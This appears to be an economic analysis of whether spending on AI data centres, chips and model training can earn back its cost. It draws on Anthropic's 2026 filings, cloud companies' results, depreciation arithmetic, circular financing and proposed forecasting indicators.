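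In June 2024 the bank Goldman Sachs published a broader argument against AI spending. It expected companies to spend about $1 trillion on AI over the following years, and its head of equity research, Jim Covello, argued that AI had to solve complex problems to justify its cost and was not designed to do so. This was a reason to think AI could never pay for itself, beyond any shortfall in the figures, and it has failed, because companies now pay for AI agents that carry out long software projects. In its 2026 model, which Wang and Chen cite, Goldman estimates AI capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026 alone and $1.6 trillion a year by 2031.

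In 2025 Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) would justify the data centres that companies were proposing for the next decade. This claim is hard to test because people disagree about what counts as AGI. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Cahn's Sequoia colleague Pat Grady told a university's investment committee in September 2026 that AGI had arrived the previous November. Cahn, however, had predicted in *AI in 2026* that data centres and AGI would both be delayed that year while users adopted AI faster, and he was clearly right about adoption.

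In 2024, Cahn expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value and thought that overbuilding would mainly harm investors. Dionysius Lardner's figures supported the same position on the railways in 1846. A few good quarters from one company cannot refute Cahn's view.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Until 2026, outsiders knew what the leading AI companies earned only from leaks and estimates. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

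| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Margin before pay in shares and donation charges | 19% | 15% |

Revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

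The operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The lower margin in the table's last row matters more than the operating loss because it excludes those charges. Anthropic attributes the decline largely to computing capacity that it rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business, since most of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

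The strongest evidence that AI can pay for itself is how little cash Anthropic has used. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Uber, by contrast, accumulated more than $30 billion of losses before its first annual operating profit.

Anthropic's spending commitments are the critics' strongest evidence. Nolan puts them at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion alone equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $90 billion a year, more than the company's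 total spending now.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would quickly reduce the company's margins. Its long contracts for computing should lower the cost of each unit, but they also commit Anthropic to spending that it could otherwise have cut.

In 2025, its latest audited year, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue covered 38 per cent of its costs, whereas Uber's passengers paid about 80 per cent of the full cost of their trips in 2015. Part of OpenAI's loss came from training future models, which complicates the comparison.

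### The cloud companies' cash

The cloud companies own most of the data centres, and their results mix AI with older services. According to Arpu, investors reacted very differently to two of these companies' mid-2026 results. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent so much that its free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) turned negative for the quarter, and its shares fell 6 per cent. Microsoft's shares rose 15 per cent after its cloud business, Azure, grew 43 per cent and passed $100 billion in yearly revenue while the company's free cash flow stayed positive. Arpu also notes that an accounting change had lowered Microsoft's capital spending forecast to $175 billion, although its plans were largely the same.

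Amazon as a whole also spent more cash than it brought in over the year to September, despite record profits in its cloud division. In one quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion and spent $16.4 billion on capital investment.

Negative free cash flow doesn't show that an investment will fail. Starlink's division had negative free cash flow in 2023 and positive free cash flow two years later. Azure's growth doesn't show that AI has recovered any of its cost, either. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that the largest cloud companies do not publish AI revenue and profit separately, and older services probably still supply most of their cloud revenue.

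### Profit on serving a model and return on all capital

Anthropic can look very profitable or barely profitable, depending on which costs a writer includes. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cites an 85 per cent margin from the company's filing as evidence against the doubters. PitchBook (2026), working from outside before the accounts were public, estimated the second-quarter gross margin at about 44 per cent. Operating expenses were 91 per cent of revenue in the same quarter.

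An 85 per cent margin must therefore leave out most of what Anthropic spends. If it applied to all second-quarter revenue, serving customers would have cost $1.7 billion, and another $8.9 billion would have gone on everything else, including training, research and staff. A high margin on serving contradicts the claim that AI companies lose money on each request and would lose more as they grew. It shows that more sales would help to pay the other costs, but not that sales are large enough to cover them.

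Operating profit accounts for more costs, and it is a fairly demanding test for Anthropic because the company rents most of its computing. The rent normally includes something toward the owner's chips and buildings, so an AI company that covers its rent is helping to repay the owner's investment. But the owner still bears the loss if the contract ends before the equipment has paid for itself or if the rent was too low.

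Investors who bought Anthropic's shares need much more than an operating profit. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that revenue from the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would have to grow 50 to 65 per cent a year. Its revenue grew 47 per cent in that quarter alone, so the target isn't absurd, but it is well above the revenue of today's largest cloud businesses. PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70 to 81 per cent less if its gross margin were below 35 per cent. Investors accepted that risk, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public sale in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

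### How long the chips last

In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the investor Paul Kedrosky's warning that AI data centres, unlike railways, were short-lived and needed frequent new hardware. Kedrosky estimated that spending on them, as a share of national income, was about 20 per cent of spending at the peak of the railway boom. A smaller investment can still require more revenue each year than a larger one if its assets wear out sooner.

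The table applies the required-revenue formula to Cahn's $750 billion for 2026. It assumes a 10 per cent cost of capital, with half of the money spent on chips and half on buildings, power and cooling equipment that last 15 years.

| Life of the chips | Needed for chips | Needed for everything else | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $151 billion | $49 billion | $200 billion |
| 5 years | $99 billion | $49 billion | $148 billion |
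| 6 years | $86 billion | $49 billion | $135 billion |

These totals exclude electricity, staff and research. Cahn's $1.5 trillion, spread over five years, is $300 billion a year, which would leave about $150 billion a year for those costs. His rule of thumb is therefore not especially strict if chips last five years.

Companies choose the number of years over which they depreciate equipment, and a longer period raises reported profit without changing cash flow. Dubach estimates yearly depreciation on $690 billion of capital spending at $115 billion to $140 billion, which corresponds to periods of about six and five years respectively. Whether the spending pays for itself depends on how much an old chip can still earn once better ones are on sale.

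Sequoia Capital's 2024 update explains why the rent for AI chips could fall quickly. Nvidia's next chip promised 2.5 times the performance for 25 per cent more money, which would halve the purchase price of each unit of computing. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip that costs $3,000 a year to run. It needs rent of about $10,900 a year to earn 10 per cent over five years. If a better chip halves rents after two years, the owner keeps the old one running, since $5,450 is still more than the running cost. But after five years it has recovered only 63 per cent of what it needed, and it would need about 14 more years at the lower rent to recover the rest.

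Rents have not followed that pattern recently, because customers want more computing than suppliers can provide. Older chips remain in demand, and a buyer who expected them to be nearly worthless by now would have been too pessimistic. Carpinelli and colleagues found in January 2026 that new AI data centres would pay back their cost quickly at current rents and utilisation. They used the same method as the critics but reached the opposite conclusion. Their calculation holds today's rents fixed, although the shortage that supports them could end as more data centres open. They also warn that short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand could create wider economic risks.

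### The price and cost of a token

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price for any given quality of answer keeps falling. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that costs must fall at least as fast for companies to keep the same return on their capital. Much of the cost is hardware, so a company lowers its costs mainly by getting more work out of each chip.

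Their paper describes one way to do so. A chip works faster on average when it handles many requests together, but a few very long requests fill its memory and hold up the short ones. The researchers took an hour of peak traffic and sent short, medium and long requests to separate groups of chips. Short requests made up about 70 per cent of the total, and their group could then handle 14 times as many at once as the group for long ones. Microsoft needed roughly half as many GPUs for the same traffic. A saving like this can pay for only one halving of prices, and rivals can copy it.

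Lower prices have so far reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Sales would have been about 3.5 per cent higher without the cuts, assuming customers had used the models just as much.

Usage has grown partly because each task now takes more tokens. A chat answer might use 100 tokens, while an agent, which plans and carries out a task in many steps, might use 5,000. At $10 per million tokens, the chat answer brings in a tenth of a cent. If the price falls by 80 per cent to $2 per million, the agent's task brings in one cent, ten times as much.

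Casado's colleague Ben Horowitz expects demand for tokens to grow by nearly 1,000 per cent a year, or about elevenfold. If prices halved each year, annual revenue would rise to 5.5 times its previous level, but if they fell by 90 per cent, it would rise by only 10 per cent. Horowitz's forecast leaves out price, as did the forecasts of internet traffic in 2000.

Critics also doubt that today's prices cover today's costs. In *Portents Of Doom*, DSHR (2026) argues that AI companies had attracted customers with subsidies they could no longer afford, and that this made their forecasts of the market far too optimistic. Anthropic's margins weaken the claim for its business as a whole, but it could still be losing money on particular products, such as flat-price subscriptions used by very heavy customers.

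### Training: a running cost or an investment

A company has to train a model before it can sell anything, and the next model usually costs more. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model in the first year. In the second year that model brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while the company spends $4 billion training the next model.

| | Cash in the second year | The first model over its life |
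|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of serving | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of training | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Result | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |

Defenders prefer the second column, in which each model earns back the cost of its own training and losses come only from investing in a bigger one. Critics prefer the first, because a company that stopped training would soon lose its customers to a rival with a better model. The second column fairly measures a past model, but it doesn't show whether the $4 billion will be recovered. Spending that a company must repeat every year to keep its customers is also hard to distinguish from a running cost.

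The sales a model needs to recover its training cost depend on the margin on serving it. Casado puts the cost of training a leading model at $3 billion to $5 billion and thinks it needs about $10 billion of sales to break even. A $5 billion model that must earn back its cost plus a 10 per cent return in one year needs $6.5 billion of sales at an 85 per cent margin, or $12.5 billion at 44 per cent. A model that stayed competitive for two years would need much lower sales each year, so the sooner AI companies surpass each other's models, the harder it is for all of them to recover their training costs.

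### Sales among AI firms

Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a large customer. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to rent computing from a cloud company, which then buys $8 billion of chips from the chip maker. The cloud company would record $10 billion of sales and the chip maker $8 billion, although no one outside the three companies had paid anything.

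The economist Paul Krugman, whom an essay in Asia Times quotes, considers such flows a possible warning sign. Several real arrangements resemble the example:

- Nvidia owns about 11 per cent of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. In September 2025 it agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion;
- Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft;
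- Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, according to InterCapital, and is one of its largest suppliers of computing.

Lending customers the money to buy does not make the sales fake. Sellers have long done this for expensive equipment, and it works if the borrower later finds enough customers of its own. If the borrower doesn't, the danger depends on who bears the loss. Cahn argues in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* that in 2025 the largest cloud companies passed the risk of weak demand to smaller cloud firms and chip makers. Those companies depend on AI for much more of their income, so they would have fewer other profits to absorb a loss.

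Circular deals also inflate profits in good times. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because its Anthropic shares had become more valuable. That gain came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly, and it would reverse if they lowered their valuation.

Adding the sales of chip makers, cloud companies and AI companies can count the same dollar up to three times. Counting only what final customers pay avoids this. Apoorv Agrawal, an investor at Altimeter Capital, told students at Stanford that about three quarters of roughly $300 billion in new AI revenue over two years had gone to chips, as Wallstreetcn reports in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*. The companies that use the chips took in about a third as much as the companies that sold them. Under Cahn's rule, they would have to take in four times as much as the chip sellers over the chips' life.

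### Revenue from outside the technology sector

Investors can pay for chips only for so long, so the argument ultimately depends on how much other industries and households will spend. About 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, but that figure includes software start-ups as well as banks and hospitals. Coding has been the clearest success, which suggests that a good share of that revenue comes from technology companies.

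Some of those customers are spending investors' money. Cahn (2026) wrote *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* at the end of November, while AI shares were falling. He observes that AI start-ups have few staff and spend almost everything on GPUs. Older software companies could survive a bad year by cutting jobs, but these start-ups would have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt, and the AI companies that sell to them would lose revenue. Cahn still thought that AI's capabilities had never been stronger, and cited recent progress in chip design, hardware engineering and battery research. He called only the level of capital spending unsustainable.

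The defenders answer that AI will take over work that companies now pay people to do. Grady therefore compares AI with a services market worth $10 trillion to $20 trillion a year, not with the $650 billion that customers spend on software. Cahn's $600 billion a year would be 92 per cent of the software market but only 3 to 6 per cent of the services market.

DSHR ridicules SpaceX's forecast of a $28.5 trillion market, which is nearly as large as the American economy. A large market is weak evidence on its own that AI can pay for itself, because its size measures what customers spend now, not what they would pay an AI company for the same work. If AI does a $100 task for $5 and competitors keep the price there, customers save $95 and the AI company's market is a twentieth of the original.

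Consumer spending is easier to measure and much smaller. Agrawal puts ChatGPT's income at about $10 a year for each of its roughly one billion users, 95 per cent of whom pay nothing. Google's parent earns about $100 per user and Meta about $70, mostly from advertising. If ChatGPT matched Meta's revenue per user, it would bring in $70 billion a year, more than five times OpenAI's 2025 revenue but only about an eighth of the $600 billion.

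## Forecasting AI deployment from the record

Cahn's calculation is about whether the companies that pay for data centres will get their money back. People often treat it as a forecast of how far AI will spread, but the debate contains three separate questions:

- Will people and companies use AI widely?
- Will the companies that sell it make an operating profit?
- Will the first investors earn a normal return?

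EconoFact describes three ways in which a technology boom can end, and each implies different answers.

| How the boom ends | Wide use | Operating profit | First investors repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed expectations: the technology does less than people hoped | Limited at first | For a few firms | Mostly not |
| Profitability bust: the technology works, but sellers cannot keep the gains | Yes | For a few firms | Mostly not |
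| Shakeout: a few sellers drive out the rest | Yes | For the winners | Only those who backed the winners |

An investor cannot tell from a loss alone whether expectations were too high or competition was too strong. Suppose a machine must earn $100 to repay its owner and earns only $60. The owner may have sold 100 hours at 60 cents because rivals forced the price down, or 60 hours at a dollar because demand was weak. The loss is the same, but customers use the machine two thirds more in the first case. A "no" to the third question should therefore lower a forecast of AI use only to the extent that weak demand is the cause.

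### After the first owners lose

Once an asset is built, its owner does best to run it whenever the price covers the running cost. The second owners of Iridium's satellites and Global Crossing's cables bought them cheaply after a bust. Such buyers can charge prices that would have ruined the builder, so use can keep growing.

Assets bought at a low price can keep running, but their use can continue after they wear out only if customers pay enough to cover the cost of new ones. Concorde kept flying after governments absorbed its cost, but no airline bought new ones. British railways lasted for decades, so their owners could put off most rebuilding. Chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, so after a bust AI companies would soon find out whether new chips paid for themselves.

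### A forecast for $100 billion of chips

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips, and its investors expect 10 per cent a year. The chips must earn $40.2 billion a year above running costs if they last 3 years, $26.4 billion if they last 5 and $18.7 billion if they last 8. A forecast also needs running costs, utilisation and the path of prices. The inputs here are invented:

- the chips last five years;
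- electricity, staff and space cost $10 billion a year;
- customers pay for 75 per cent of the available hours;
- the price of an hour falls by 20 per cent a year.

Running costs raise the sum needed from $26.4 billion to $36.4 billion a year. Because a quarter of the hours go unsold, the price must be high enough that selling every hour would bring in $48.5 billion. Falling prices raise the target again, since the early years must make up for the later ones. The first year's revenue at full use, F, has to satisfy

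F × u × (1 − q^L) / (r + d) = K + C × (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / r, where q = (1 − d) / (1 + r)

Here u is utilisation, d the yearly fall in price, C the yearly running cost, K the price of the chips, L their life in years and r the cost of capital. The left side is the present value of the revenue and the right side is the present value of the costs. With these inputs, F is $69.3 billion. The table changes one input at a time.

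| Input | Favourable value | F needed | Unfavourable value | F needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 90% | $57.7 billion | 50% | $103.9 billion |
| Yearly fall in price | None | $48.5 billion | 30% | $82.1 billion |
| Running costs | $5 billion | $59.7 billion | $15 billion | $78.8 billion |
| Life of the chips | 8 years | $66.5 billion | 3 years | $81.2 billion |
| Cost of capital | 5% | $64.3 billion | 15% | $74.4 billion |

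Utilisation affects the result most, followed by the fall in price. The ranges are guesses, and the fall in price would matter more if utilisation fell only to 60 per cent. Utilisation and prices are also likely to worsen together, because a glut leaves chips idle and pushes rents down. With utilisation at 50 per cent and prices falling by 30 per cent a year, F rises to $123 billion.

Chip life, which critics argue about most, matters less here because an hour of chip time in the eighth year sells for only a fifth of its first-year price. If prices held steady, the difference between a three-year and an eight-year life would be about twice as large. Goldman Sachs similarly argues that a few assumptions determine how much capital the whole buildout needs, while others get more attention than they deserve.

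If the chips could earn only $60 billion in the first year at full use, customers would pay $151 billion over five years. Subtracting $50 billion in running costs and $100 billion for the chips would leave an operating profit of about $1 billion. After allowing for the 10 per cent return, investors would recover 82 cents of each dollar. Customers would have kept the chips three quarters busy throughout, and the chips would have barely covered their costs, but investors would not have earned the 10 per cent return.

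### What a bust would leave behind

At the start of the third year, a buyer could pay about $34 billion for those chips and earn 10 per cent. If a bust halved the hourly rent, the chips would be worth about $5 billion. The new owner would run them for two more years and then switch them off, because the rent would no longer cover the running cost. Cheap second-hand computing would therefore not last long.

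Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI may not leave the public with useful assets the way railways, power stations and fibre did. He estimates that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. If a bust came in 2027, he expects that a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be almost worthless to a new competitor, because the largest cloud companies would already be using better ones.

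His other argument is that AI's owners can keep more of the gains than railways and power companies could. Railways charged by weight and distance, and power companies by the kilowatt-hour, eventually at regulated rates. Both knew little about which customers were prospering and rarely competed with them. AI companies can see how customers use their models, and many also sell software of their own. But if AI's owners can keep the gains, the first investors are more likely to be repaid. The argument is therefore about who benefits from AI, and gives little reason to expect less AI to be deployed.

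An AI campus's buildings and power connection last longer than its chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment and one third for buildings and power. A company that bought a bankrupt campus's buildings and power connection at half price and installed new chips would spend about a sixth less than it would on a new campus. It would also save time, since a new grid connection can take several years.

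The saving could be smaller, because the buildings can become outdated too. Traditional server racks drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while the latest AI racks draw more than 100 and increasingly need liquid cooling. Many older data centres cannot house them without extensive work, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns in an earlier draft that today's buildings could face the same problem. The public may also have to pay some of the costs. Woods (2026) points out in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?* that somebody must still finance the transmission lines if AI grows less than expected.

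Obsolescence also has a benefit that Kshirsagar leaves out. Chips lose their value quickly because newer ones do the same work for less. If each generation halves the cost of a unit of computing, capacity that cost $100 billion can be replaced two generations later for $25 billion. The first investors lose heavily, but keeping the same capacity in use takes far less new money. This depends on chip makers continuing to improve their products after a bust has cut their sales.

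Trained models do not wear out. Kshirsagar accepts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be the useful assets that a bust leaves behind. The economist Jason Furman gives a reason to expect that they would be good enough. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with Krugman (2026), he compared better models to cars that go 1,000 miles an hour instead of 200, a difference that matters to racing drivers but not to most people.

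Furman also doubts that sellers can keep their customers, since Claude will explain how to move to ChatGPT if a user complains about the bill. That weakens the claim that owners will keep the gains, although a company that has built agents into its own systems may find it harder to switch than an individual does. Kshirsagar is probably right that little of the cheap hardware left by a bust would last long. His argument is less convincing as a prediction that AI use would shrink.

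### When the money stops first

Deployment can slow even if AI would have paid for itself, because lenders can stop lending before anyone knows whether it will. This risk has grown as companies have borrowed more. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, dates the shift to late 2025, when the major AI companies' capital spending began to exceed their operating cash flow and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt.

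AI debt issues worldwide then fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Large deals can make monthly totals vary widely, but Parekh also quotes a data-centre executive who said that finance had become much harder to get. He expects companies to finish the buildout more slowly rather than abandon it.

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows why lenders might become cautious. Its joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time from 2029, and can leave at each renewal if it pays any shortfall between the site's sale value and a guaranteed minimum. This guarantee protects lenders as long as Meta can pay. Without such a guarantee, a 10 per cent fall in cash flow could wipe out the owners' stake in a project with this much debt, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮*,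 a Chinese summary of an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh.

British railway companies in the 1830s could sue shareholders who stopped paying for their shares, so building continued through a depression. AI lenders must usually honour deals they have signed, but they can refuse the next project. Suppose computing capacity would have grown by 60 per cent next year, but lenders finance nothing new and 10 per cent of the old chips are retired. Capacity would fall by 10 per cent instead. If engineers also doubled the work each chip did, use would still grow by 80 per cent, but with the new chips it would have more than tripled.

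A halt in lending could help those who had already built data centres. If demand held up, the shortage would keep their chips in use and their rents high. AI would then spread more slowly while its first investors did better, so slow deployment would not prove that data centres could not pay for themselves.

### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use companies' spending to infer what they must believe. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Their investment from 2024 to 2027 would total $2.45 trillion, based on forecasts for 2026 and the paper's own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027.

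They assume that the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, which corresponds to a four-year life, and that the $155 billion was just enough to replace it. The companies therefore started with $620 billion of equipment. In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity. If productivity is multiplied by x, companies have to:

- replace $155 billion of old equipment in 2024;
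- add 620 × (x − 1) billion dollars of new equipment;
- replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, which costs 465x billion dollars.

Setting the sum equal to $2,452 billion gives x = 2.7. The model's required return of 15 per cent does not affect this result, because it applies both before and after the jump. The calculation also assumes that the last dollar invested only breaks even. If companies expect to earn more, they must be expecting a larger jump.

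Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. Jessica Wachter explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip".

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra output from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
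| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Even the lowest result is far above the estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI can do and expected a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But the probabilities are assumptions about the future, and the first jump of 2.7 is an estimate of what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as the fibre companies were, or may be overbuilding because each hopes to win the market.

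To test the second possibility, they calculated the jump for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even companies that expected to win the race for the market would need a large gain. If spending in 2027 matched the 2026 forecast of $755 billion, the combined figure would still be about 2.4.

The method cannot show that AI will repay its investors, because it assumes that they are investing sensibly. It would also have found a big expected gain from British railway spending in 1846, but the lines then earned less than half the revenue that investors needed. The method is useful for making the disagreement precise, because someone who expects much less than a 2.7-fold gain must also think that five of the world's largest companies are spending too much.

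### Larger than the railways

In a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on AI data centres, power and chips will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. The table's later figures for electrification and highways come from the Chinese summary.

| Share of US GDP, yearly average | March 2026 draft | September 2026 version or October interview |
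|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Railways, late nineteenth century | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The historical figures are rough. The estimate for electrification, for example, was halved within months. In an interview for Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled the figures on different bases, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). He also said that the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, the nearest equivalent, so the two are not directly comparable. Without computing equipment, AI investment would average about 1.2 per cent of GDP, roughly half the railway figure.

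The comparison measures spending, so it cannot show whether AI will pay for itself. By the required-revenue formula, the assets would have to earn about $1.6 trillion a year above running costs by 2032 if companies spread the $10.3 trillion evenly over eight years, chips lasted five years and buildings fifteen, and investors expected a 10 per cent return. Cahn estimates that AI must now earn about $600 billion a year, a figure that includes running costs.

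EconoTimes reports that in Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, 183 gigawatts of the capacity companies have planned will open by 2032, 117 gigawatts will open later, and 227 gigawatts, or 43 per cent of the total, will never open. Abandoned projects will therefore be poor evidence against his forecast unless they exceed that share.

### Questions that later evidence can settle

Cahn's estimate that chips bought in 2026 must bring in $1.5 trillion cannot be checked until about 2031, so forecasters need earlier measures. Federal Reserve staff (2026) have collected several public series, including the cost of computing and the length of tasks that AI can complete. They call the largest cloud companies' capital spending one of the main proxies for demand for AI infrastructure, but this spending gives little information about final customers.

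The thresholds in the table are judgements, and a forecaster should write them down before the results arrive.

| What to forecast | Date | Source | Result that should change a forecaster's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American firms that use AI | December 2027 | Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | No rise since December 2026: lower the forecast of wide use |
| Anthropic's operating result for 2027 | Early 2028 | Its annual report | A loss above 10% of revenue counts against lasting profit; a profit above 10% counts against the sceptics |
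| Capital spending in 2027 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | Early 2028 | Their annual and quarterly reports | Less than $755 billion: expect slower deployment |
| Hourly rent of one named chip, such as Nvidia's H100 | December 2027 | A price index chosen in advance | A fall of more than 30% in a year: lower the forecast of repayment |
| New American data-centre capacity opened from 2026 to 2028 | Early 2029 | NLR, the US energy laboratory | Less than 36 gigawatts, the amount under construction in early 2026: Van Nieuwerburgh's central case is probably out of reach |
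| Any write-down of AI equipment above $10 billion by one of the five companies | End of 2028 | Their annual reports | One such write-down: its first investors probably will not earn a normal return on that equipment |

Chip rents are most informative when read alongside the survey of firms. If rents fall by half while many more firms use AI, investors are losing money because computing has become cheap, and deployment should continue. If rents and use both fall, customers want less AI than the builders expected, and a forecaster should lower estimates of both use and repayment. If spending falls while rents rise, a shortage of finance is the more likely cause, and use should pick up once lenders return.
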